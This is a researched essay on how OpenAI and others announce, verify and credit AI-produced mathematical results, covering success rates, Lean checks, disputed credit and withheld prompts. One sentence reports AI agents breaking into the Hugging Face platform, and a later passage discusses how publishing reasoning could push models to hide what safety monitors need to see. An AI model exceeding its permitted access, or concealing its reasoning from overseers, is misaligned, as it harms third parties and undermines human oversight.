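OpenAI published ten results in August 2026 and gave a cost of under $2,000 for each, but didn't say how many attempts it had made. Three weeks later, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour was right, the success rate was 2%, and if the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent up to about $100,000 for each result.

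Calegari didn't know how close his source was to OpenAI, and he admitted that he might be inclined to believe a number that matched his expectations. A commenter had also heard that OpenAI had many unreleased results. If so, the ten weren't its only successes and the true rate was higher. The 2% is therefore weak evidence, but OpenAI could have given the actual rate in one sentence.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

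In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised other posts and acknowledged that the model had located existing papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

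The solutions were real, but GPT-5 had found them in existing papers rather than working them out, as had been claimed. Checking the proofs would not have exposed this. Finding a forgotten paper that answers a question is useful, as Terence Tao and other mathematicians stressed, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

The problem continued after OpenAI's embarrassment. In February 2026, Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported that one recent proof from the company Axiom was a misrepresented literature search result.

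A record of the model's web searches can expose this kind of mistake, because it shows which papers the model opened. It doesn't help if the model reproduces a solution from its training data. The developer can search that data for the theorem, though a solution in other notation or another language is easy to miss. Outsiders usually can't search the data, but they can avoid the difficulty by testing the model on problems whose solutions nobody has published.

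### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians, including a Fields medallist, took that approach in February 2026 with a challenge called First Proof. They contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. Most were lemmas, small theorems proved on the way to a bigger one. The organisers posted their encrypted solutions and gave everyone about a week to try the problems before the solutions were due to be decrypted, just before midnight on 13 February.

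This design deals with several of the questions in the first table. The answers aren't online, so the model can't look them up. The company doesn't choose the problems, and everyone knows there are ten, so it can't leave out the ones its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, who was not involved, told Scientific American that it seemed a much better experiment than any he had seen.

It does not rule out human help. OpenAI itself said that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. It also does not limit how many times a company runs its model on each problem.

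OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems and at first thought that six were probably right. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it lost confidence in its answer to problem 2. It still thought its answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct, and several others were still under review. The company's specialists had misjudged a proof that they had every reason to read closely, so a developer's statement that its experts believe a proof is correct is only moderate evidence.

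OpenAI was fairly open about the help its model had received:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt.
- After experts had commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- Staff passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

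OpenAI called this limited supervision and conceded that the process was not as clean as a proper experiment. Telling a model which of its own ideas to pursue helps it less than giving it the idea, but the suggestions could still have made a big difference, because knowing which idea to pursue is a large part of a mathematician's skill. The example prompts that OpenAI added to its paper were meant to simulate the staff's exchanges with the model and are not a record of what the staff typed.

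"The model" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI was still training it that week. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, a later one solved problem 6, and problem 4 followed two days after that. The list of five therefore combines results from several versions, and perhaps no single version could have solved all five.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, in FirstProof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) counts six problems as solved (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), based on the majority view of expert reviewers, who disagreed about problem 8. Aletheia returned no solution to the other four. Google DeepMind described the work as autonomous and published the raw prompts and outputs. Readers can check that these prompts contain no mathematical hints, but they have to trust Google DeepMind that there were no others.

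### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI gave much better information about failures in October, when it published papers on the results it had announced in September and on many others. It released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, each group covering one problem. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI and Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

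Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42% on 10 October. Buzzard's Xena post of 12 November gave a figure of around 45%, but that was for papers with any Lean code at all, which would be about 325 papers. Some Lean files may also have been added between the two counts, since OpenAI had promised to add more as it obtained them.

Neither figure measures the share of papers whose main theorem Lean has confirmed. Buzzard's count of 290 includes about 38 files that leave out the paper's main theorem. Excluding them leaves roughly 250, or about a third of the papers if each has one main theorem.

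The rest depend on the written proofs. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned in the introduction to its files that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI had dated the folder for one of the three 18 September, which suggests that the error went unnoticed inside the company for more than two weeks, though it was public for less than a day. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

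Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One of the most important shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either one when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, the proof has a gap.

### What the success rate measures

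Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. But OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which would be 5.9% of those tried. In another 27% of the 372, the model solved a special case. The 5.9% figure is the better measure of how often the model settles a problem it is given, and it would fall a little if more papers turned out to be wrong.

Either figure describes only this model on this collection of problems, and a different choice of problems can change it greatly. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 were minor questions that few people had worked on, and the model solved 360 of them. It would then have solved only 12 of the other 3,600, or one in 300, and the overall rate would still be 9.3%. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier announcement had implied a success rate of 45%. The most likely explanation for the difference is a harder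 or less selective list of problems, since the model is unlikely to have become five times worse in a few weeks.

The rate also doesn't measure what the model could do with more time, since a problem it failed to solve in a few hours might be solvable in a week. There is no human rate to compare it with, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures either.

OpenAI reported that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for hard questions. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each result took about 32 hours, nearly eleven times the reported figure, and cost $1,100 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for a research paper.

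The average may also be a poor guide to the most celebrated results. OpenAI acknowledged that its theorem on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so the theorem does not show what one prompt can achieve. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

For most of the release, the largest gap is the missing prompts. Ten results came with both prompts and reasoning summaries, and the other 362 came with neither. Outsiders can't tell whether "a single prompt" was a bare statement of the problem or three pages of expert advice. OpenAI's announcement also gives statistics on the attempted problems but doesn't list them, and a specialist would need the list to judge how hard they were.

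### A reporting checklist

Jiang, Liang and colleagues, whose survey has Tao among its senior authors, propose a checklist for reports of AI mathematics. They argue for evaluating a recorded version of the whole workflow: the target statement, the model and its tools, the proof checker's settings, the intermediate files, the computing, the human interventions and the reviews. Their checklist groups the evidence under six headings, which can be applied to OpenAI's October release as follows.

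| Heading | What a reader needs to know | What was available for the October release |
|---|---|---|
| Target and specification | The exact problem, and whether the formal statement matches it | Papers and Lean statements, many not yet compared |
| Correctness and scope of verification | Which parts somebody or something has checked | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results in the first week, and a warning about the rest |
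| Workflow and resources | The model, tools, computing and attempts | Average computing and about 4,000 attempts, but few prompts |
| Artifacts and reproducibility | Whether others can get the files and repeat the work | Public papers and Lean files, but no access to the model |
| Human contribution and provenance | Who or what supplied each important idea | A general statement that most results took one prompt |
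| Originality, significance and outside review | What is new, and which independent experts agree | Public papers for experts to judge, and a promise of better citations in future |

The demands depend on the kind of claim. Jiang and colleagues distinguish benchmark theorems, additions to an existing code library, formalization projects and claims to have answered an open research question. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem was a formalization project, so nobody expected the theorem to be new. The October papers claim to answer open questions, so all six headings apply to them.

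Jiang and colleagues also separate three activities that people call "reproducing" an AI result: rebuilding the formal proof from its files, running the model again, and having mathematicians reconstruct the argument themselves. Outsiders can rebuild many of the October proofs and reconstruct the arguments, which tests whether they are right. Without the model, outsiders can't repeat the process that produced the proofs, so they can't test OpenAI's account of that process.

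A completed checklist is still the developer's own account. It would help with the attempt count if the developer committed to its list of problems by posting a hash of the list before the run, then released the list afterwards. It then couldn't quietly drop the failures from that list. It could still have tried some of the problems in advance, so a list chosen by outsiders, as in First Proof, is better.

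### Should developers publish the full reasoning?

Modern models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the full text would be the most detailed evidence of how a model found a proof. OpenAI gave no reason in its October announcement for publishing ten summaries instead. When it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, though, it said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that it would hide the raw text from users because of competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

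The competitive worry is that a rival could use the text to train its own model to reason in the same way. This is a serious concern for a service that answers millions of questions, but it is much less convincing for a few hundred mathematical proofs. It hardly applies to the prompts, which OpenAI's staff wrote and which reveal little about the model. Willison complained about the August release because he wanted to see the prompts.

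The argument about monitoring is better. A company that shows the model's reasoning to the public has a motive to train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and the model might then stop writing down what the company's safety staff most need to see. But a company can publish selected records without training the model on how they look. It can also show them in confidence to a few independent mathematicians, which would also answer the competitive worry.

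Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so one complete record could be longer than a hundred novels. Nobody would read it all, but outsiders could search it for a paper's title, a web address or a hint from a staff member.

A summary is a poor substitute for the model's full reasoning when readers want to know how a result was found and how many attempts failed. In August, OpenAI had the model write an account of how it found each proof, based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. Such an account can help a mathematician follow the proof, but it can also omit the abandoned approaches and the paper that supplied the key idea, and readers would not be able to tell. Leech and colleagues were right to object when OpenAI called its October summaries "reasoning traces".

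Even the full text might omit something that influenced the model, such as a solution it remembered from training. Watching the model attempt new problems would be a stronger test. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model, which would let outsiders run this test. The problems would have to be new because the 722 papers have been online since October, and a model could find them with a web search or learn them in later training.

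## Whether the result is new and properly credited

Even a complete record of prompts and failed attempts can't show whether somebody published the model's main idea years earlier. Readers have to compare the proof with other people's work to find that out, and a proof checker doesn't make that comparison. Lean's kernel would accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes from anyone who submitted it today. A written proof can also be correct even if its best idea comes from a paper it doesn't cite.

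A developer that calls a result new may mean that the theorem is new, that the proof is new, or both. Most good research proves new theorems partly with old ideas, which is proper if the authors credit those ideas. Many disputes are therefore about one uncited step in the proof of a new theorem.

Language models make such omissions easy. A model learns a great deal of mathematics in training but keeps no index of which paper each idea came from, so it can reuse a technique without any sign that it has a source. Mathematicians also forget where they learned things, but they usually know the few people who work on their problem.

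In May 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that the proof did not credit very similar ideas in the literature (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). She said it would be professional malpractice if a human had known those results and left them out.

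### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI released a manuscript (249 pages by Noqta (2026)'s count), Lean files for each of the ten results, and the model's reconstruction of how it had found the proofs. OpenAI withheld the original reasoning and the prompts, so readers could compare the finished proofs with the literature but couldn't see which papers, if any, the model had drawn on.

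Two of the ten results drew complaints about credit. One result concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of a thousand dimensions or more. OpenAI's new upper bounds on this density go down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold, named after the two mathematicians who introduced a standard way to prove such bounds.

Their method starts with a function f of the distance between two points. It must be zero or negative at every distance of 2 or more, and none of the waves that make it up may have a negative weight. The method applies f to balls of radius 1, packed in a pattern that repeats in blocks of volume V with N balls in each. It adds up f over the distances from each centre in one block to every centre in the packing, itself included. Different centres are at least 2 apart, so the total is at most N × f(0). The condition on waves makes the total at least N² × I/V, where I is the integral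 of f over the whole space. So N/V, the number of balls per unit of volume, is at most f(0)/I.

In one dimension, the balls are segments of length 2. Let f fall in a straight line from 2 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 2, and stay at 0 after that. The area under its graph, counting both directions, is 4, so there can be at most 2/4 of a segment per unit of length. Since each segment has length 2, the segments fill at most the whole line, which is correct but not new. In a thousand dimensions, finding a good f is very hard, and a new method for doing so would merit a paper.

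Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that OpenAI took one of his arguments. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. Even if Miller is right, the bound could still be new and correct.

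The other complaint concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone. A group is sofic if shuffles of finitely many points can imitate it as closely as you like. The whole numbers under addition are an easy example. Put 1,000 points in a circle and let the number k move every point k places round. Moving 3 places and then 4 is the same as moving 7, and small numbers all give different moves. The numbers 0 and 1,000 give the same move, but a bigger circle fixes that. For other groups, the shuffles may fail to match the group at a small share of the points. For 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic, and OpenAI's paper constructs one that isn't.

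Mathematicians had come closer to this result than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Its key step combines ideas from two papers, and *ThanksNOTgiving*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, identifies the earlier one as a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun. Kun showed that for groups with a rigidity condition called property (T), any good imitation splits almost entirely into expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks. Kun and Andreas Thom of TU Dresden took this further in 2019. Scientific American quotes Thom describing OpenAI's construction as creative and elementary.

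Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge, who raised this complaint, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and it later changed the wording. The sphere-packing complaint is more serious, because it concerns the paper that other mathematicians will cite.

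A third result also built on earlier work, by Henry Yuen, who did not object. In 2016 Yuen studied games in which two cooperating players who share quantum entanglement can't always win. He proved that their chance of winning many copies at once falls polynomially with the number of copies, and the model proved that it falls exponentially. thezvi reproduces Yuen's comments in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Yuen was pleased that the proof starts where his own paper left off, but he found the reconstructed reasoning "interesting but opaque" because it introduces the crucial idea without explaining why anyone would try it. Without that explanation, readers can't use the reconstruction to trace where the idea came from.

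### The word "misconduct"

Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately and systematically disregarding earlier work, and said this pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Taking responsibility for correctness doesn't address Miller's complaint, which was about credit.

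US federal policy on research misconduct, which covers only research connected with federal funding, defines plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. Failing to give credit counts as misconduct only if somebody acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count.

Nobody has published evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of Miller's argument and chose to leave it out, so calling the omission deliberate goes too far. Calling it reckless is easier to defend, because by August OpenAI had already mistaken published solutions to Erdős problems for new ones, and Wood had warned about uncredited ideas in the May proof. OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts, so the company can't attribute the whole omission to the model.

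### How OpenAI reached the Navier–Stokes result

In September the argument moved from published papers to private drafts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on blow-up, in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. With a smooth outside force, they first proved it for equations that describe a fluid seeping through a porous material, and later for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Their accounts and OpenAI's give these dates:

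| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that others have solved two Millennium problems, and tries its model on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force |
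| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results with Lean files |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

The two announcements came 12 hours apart, according to Quanta Magazine. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster and Alpöge had to release their work far earlier than planned.

OpenAI describes how it got there. Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved blow-up without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages. Company representatives said that a customer would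 have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

### Buckmaster's suspicion and OpenAI's answer

It is easy to construct a flow that blows up if any outside force is allowed. One can choose a velocity that becomes infinite after one second, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever is left over. But that force normally becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel so well that the force stays smooth.

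Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to do this, which Tao outlines. They start with a simple flow and add a small, localized ripple on a much finer scale. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially while the ripple barely affects the flow. Just before the blow-up, the ripple dominates the flow and becomes the base for a finer ripple. Their published results needed a rough force. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth, with extensive help from AI models.

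Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was working in this direction, so he was alarmed to hear on 6 September that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth force. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had told Alpöge that there was "very little human input", which Buckmaster also disputes. OpenAI's description of moving agents and combining their ideas supports Buckmaster on this point, even if its staff supplied no mathematics.

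The use of a force is weaker evidence than Buckmaster suggests. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the Clay problem to separate groups of agents, and two of those versions allow a smooth force. A team working through the official list would have tried those two versions without a tip.

The method is more informative, but the two sides describe it differently. At a press briefing covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means. But in outline, that proof, like the pair's, amplifies localized waves on a smooth flow and repeats the step at new scales. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. A resemblance wouldn't show that OpenAI used the pair's drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published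 the basic approach and the agents may have found it in the stored copy of the internet they could read.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the rumour influenced the company's choice of problems. Just knowing that a problem may have been solved is valuable, because a company can use that to decide where to spend $15 million on computing. In a Mastodon post quoted by Live Science, Tao warned that the AI efforts set off by such rumours could discourage mathematicians from sharing promising ideas at all.

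The two sides also disagree about what was said on 6 September. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and threatened Buckmaster's career. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, and he apologized for his remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI has recognized the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations.

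### The prompts to Codex

Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says that when he asked about this, OpenAI's staff told him the model did not look up user data, but they didn't answer when he asked again about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

In its first public statement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

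Both statements can be true, because the second covers a shorter period. The second statement would rule out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts about the August breakthrough. But it does not cover his prompts from before early July, when the project was already under way, or anything Alpöge typed. OpenAI has not published the evidence for it.

Thom had raised the same problem about the non-sofic group. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he and a colleague had spent months discussing closely related mathematics with ChatGPT. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered its training data and whether the model could access them while it worked. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. After the September statement, Thom called that answer unjustifiably broad and asked what it was based on. He had not switched off the setting that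 allows training on his chats until 29 June, so earlier chats could have been used. He was also surprised that the model had followed his route when most researchers favoured another, but he did not claim to have proof that it had drawn on his chats.

### Which records could settle it

A private draft could influence a proof if an employee reads it, an agent finds it while working, or a model learns from it in training. Each route leaves different records, and OpenAI holds most of them.

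| Question | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an employee open the drafts? | Logs of access to user data | OpenAI |
| Did the agents find them? | The agents' prompts, messages and file access | OpenAI |
| Did training use them? | Lists of the training data and how OpenAI filtered it | OpenAI |
| Could training have used them? | The plan and privacy settings on each account | OpenAI and the account holders |
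| What had OpenAI heard, and when? | Staff messages about the rumour | OpenAI, and the people who passed it on |
| What had the mathematicians proved, and when? | Dated drafts and the history of the Lean files | Buckmaster and Alpöge; OpenAI for anything they put into Codex |

Live Science reports that Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. No independent examiner is known to have reported on these records by early December 2026. Readers therefore have only the two sides' accounts, and they can't determine from the published proofs which is right.

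OpenAI has let outsiders examine internal records before. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days on the company's premises after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the data to one week. Anyone examining the Codex question would need records from all of Buckmaster and Alpöge's project, not just the five days in which OpenAI's agents found the proof.

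### The proofs without a force

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, the version most specialists care about. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also notes a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, with a Lean version. They used AI heavily for both proofs. OpenAI had announced unforced blow-up for the Euler equations in September, so the Navier–Stokes theorem is the clearer advance.

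That theorem shows that Buckmaster and Alpöge could go further than OpenAI's published result, but it is weak evidence about what happened in September. By November each side could read the other's published proofs, so success then doesn't show what either would have found alone.

### Ways to check novelty and credit

The easiest safeguard is to search the literature before release. The search should cover the main steps of the proof as well as the theorem, because someone searching only for the newest packing bound could easily miss Miller's argument. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that an idea is new, because an earlier source may be in an obscure thesis or use different terms. Even a basic search would have prevented the October 2025 claim about Erdős problems, which Olson (2025) called an embarrassing blunder in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

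Specialists can catch what a search misses if they have time. Yuen said that a researcher sent him the quantum proof a couple of days before the August announcement, but that he was too busy to look at it. A developer could easily give a few weeks' notice to the people whose work a proof builds on.

For private work, a neutral examiner could read the access logs and report the findings without publishing anyone's drafts. Good logs can show whether an employee or agent opened a file, but the examiner would also need the training data to tell whether a model was trained on it. The examiner should also choose the dates and search terms, and confirm that the logs are complete.

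Researchers can protect themselves by depositing a dated draft with a journal or archive that keeps it private, or by posting a hash commitment. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had done this in August, they could have later proved what they had at that point, and could have been under less pressure to publish early. A deposit is evidence of priority, but it can't show that anyone copied the work. It helps most if the researcher makes it before putting the draft into a company's AI tool.

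Testing a model can sometimes reveal that it was trained on a particular draft. Suppose a researcher hides a random eight-digit number in the draft. A tester then gives the model the words before the number and measures the probability it assigns to each of the 100 million possible numbers. If the hidden number ranks first, the model was almost certainly trained on the draft or a copy of it. A negative result proves little, because the company may have removed the number when anonymizing the data, or the model may have learned the idea but not the wording. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders don't have for an internal model.

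A developer could instead try an older model, whose training ended before the private drafts existed, and cut off its access to later material. If it finds the same proof, the drafts weren't necessary, but a failure may only mean that the older model is weaker. Alpöge ran a related test on OpenAI's ten August problems. Within a day, Anthropic's Fable had solved five of them with a generic prompt and no internet access, according to thezvi. This makes it more plausible that a model could find such proofs without private notes. In one of the five, Fable and OpenAI's model found essentially the same argument. That argument may be the natural one, or both models may have learned it from the same uncredited paper.

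## Why developers hold results back, and what happened when they did

OpenAI has reason to be careful with the records that could settle the dispute over Buckmaster's drafts, because they contain a customer's private work. Developers also withhold material for other reasons, some of them good. But a good reason for keeping one artifact private often doesn't apply to the others.

### Which artifacts each reason covers

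Fear of copying gives a company a reason to withhold its model and perhaps its reasoning records, but not its proofs. OpenAI's actions in August suggest that it agreed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI posted its Lean files under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them, even in a product they sell. Algorithms are a harder case because the code itself may be worth money. Google published its rule for assigning jobs to machines, but a company would have an understandable commercial motive to keep such a rule secret.

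Developers may also withhold a model because it is unfinished. OpenAI wrote in August that it tests its models on open research problems during development, so a proof can be ready well before the model that produced it. The developer may then have good reason to delay releasing the model, but it can still publish the proof.

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold a model. In September OpenAI said that mathematical discoveries may have many applications, so responsible deployment was important "beyond mathematics itself". A model that can prove hard theorems may also be able to find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects bank accounts. OpenAI has held up a model over safety concerns at least once, as Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* records. Individual theorems are rarely dangerous. A bound on how densely balls fit together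 in a thousand dimensions, for example, would not help anyone steal from a bank. An attack on widely used cryptography is an exception, and Google kept its quantum circuits secret for that reason.

Competition between companies can encourage them to withhold a proof or to publish it. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests a Caltech contest in which participants would prompt AI models to solve open problems, using $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. It accuses the major companies of an "arms race" to be first to prove well-known conjectures. A company in such a race has a reason to hide an unfinished proof, because a competitor could finish it sooner, but it also has a reason to publish the proof once it is complete. The company is most tempted to announce a theorem without its proof when it believes the result but is still checking it or writing it up. A hash commitment would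 establish the date just as well as an announcement would.

No company has said that it times mathematical results for publicity, so the only evidence is the dates. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* noted that the unit distance result of May 2026 came days before OpenAI was expected to file to go public. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered Astra's results on open problems the week OpenAI released the model. This is weak evidence, because a company with so much product news will often publish a theorem close to some of it. Publicity is not a scientific reason to withhold anything, though a delay of a few days does little harm if the company hasn't yet announced the result.

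The best reason for holding back a written proof is that a formal one is being prepared. If OpenAI had waited for Lean proofs in October, it might have avoided publishing the three papers that it withdrew over a sign error. But this reason no longer applies once the formal proof is finished, and it never applies to the formal statement, which OpenAI could publish at the start. OpenAI has also applied it inconsistently. In October it released roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but three weeks later it said it had delayed releasing another proof because it was waiting for Lean.

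### Why developers publish

A company gets little benefit from a theorem that nobody believes, so it has a reason to show the proof to independent experts, whose praise is worth far more to it than its own claims. In May OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the unit distance proof and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

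Published results also attract users. In its August announcement OpenAI mentioned a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The Mathathon letter is more critical and says that AI companies treat research mathematics as an advertising opportunity.

OpenAI says that it does not "seek academic credit" for its internal models' discoveries (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*). That may well be true of journal papers and prizes, but the company still claims a kind of credit by wanting people to know that its models made the discoveries. Publishing first is the surest way to establish that claim.

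These incentives favour publishing some artifacts much more than others. A correct proof makes a model look good. The prompts, failed attempts and list of training data can usually only make it look worse, because they may reveal a hint, a low success rate or an old paper the model could have drawn on. A developer acting purely in its own interest would therefore publish plenty of evidence that a result is true and very little about how its model found it. OpenAI's releases in August and October mostly fit this description. That doesn't prove the motive, but it gives readers a reason to insist on seeing the artifacts a company has the least incentive to publish.

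### The hundred results of September

Concerns about copying, misuse or a race do not easily explain how OpenAI handled its 21 September announcement of more than 100 solved problems. OpenAI said that the pace of progress had surprised even its mathematicians, and that staff had discussed how best to inform the field so that it could prepare and adapt. This suggests the company was worried about how so many results at once would affect the field.

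It had good reason to worry about the reception. By the day after the announcement, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The statement called for the mathematical community and AI companies to address the problems urgently. According to Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, many of them were angry that companies were putting major results on their own websites, with "abject levels of scholarship" and little effort to present the work properly.

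Rumours made matters worse. That month Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, reported on a result that OpenAI had not shown to anyone outside. A report that a company is "close" to a proof is even harder to check than an announcement that it has one, because no later event can show that the report was wrong. Such a report can still affect what people work on. Three weeks earlier, a rumour had prompted OpenAI itself to attack the Millennium problems.

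OpenAI responded to the protest statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They didn't want to be OpenAI's board, so with the company's agreement they set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, and invited others to join. The group has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant effect on mathematics. They publish their recommendations but have no power over what a company does with them.

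Martin Hairer, one of the nine, accepted even though he expected to upset many in his profession. He argued that if mathematicians refused to explain how a company should release results, they could hardly complain when it did so badly. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. Jérôme Buzzi objected in a comment that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested. Buzzi is right that OpenAI didn't need a committee to learn that authors should cite earlier work. But releasing more than a hundred theorems at once was a new problem, and Hairer admitted that the group had not yet decided how to do it.

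The group's task also limits its independence. Hairer says members signed nothing restricting what they could say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". They had to keep secrets to advise on unpublished results, so for a while they might know things that other mathematicians didn't, and OpenAI decided what to show them.

The group asked mathematicians to give their views on a form and promised not to publish any answer without the writer's approval. It received more than 600 replies. People who answer an open call are not a random sample, and neither were the nine members, as Hairer conceded. But the group heard far more opinions than nine people could have gathered from colleagues, and it used them to draft its recommendations.

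OpenAI published the papers on 6 October, 15 days after the announcement. That is a short delay in mathematics, where referees can take years, but announcing the results first left other researchers unsure which problems had been solved. A doctoral student might have spent three years on an open problem when a company announces that it has solved a hundred. Unless the company lists them, the student can't tell whether to continue, hurry or change subject. A list would have reduced this harm without revealing any of the proofs. Waiting to announce the results until the papers were ready would have avoided it, but would have given the field no warning.

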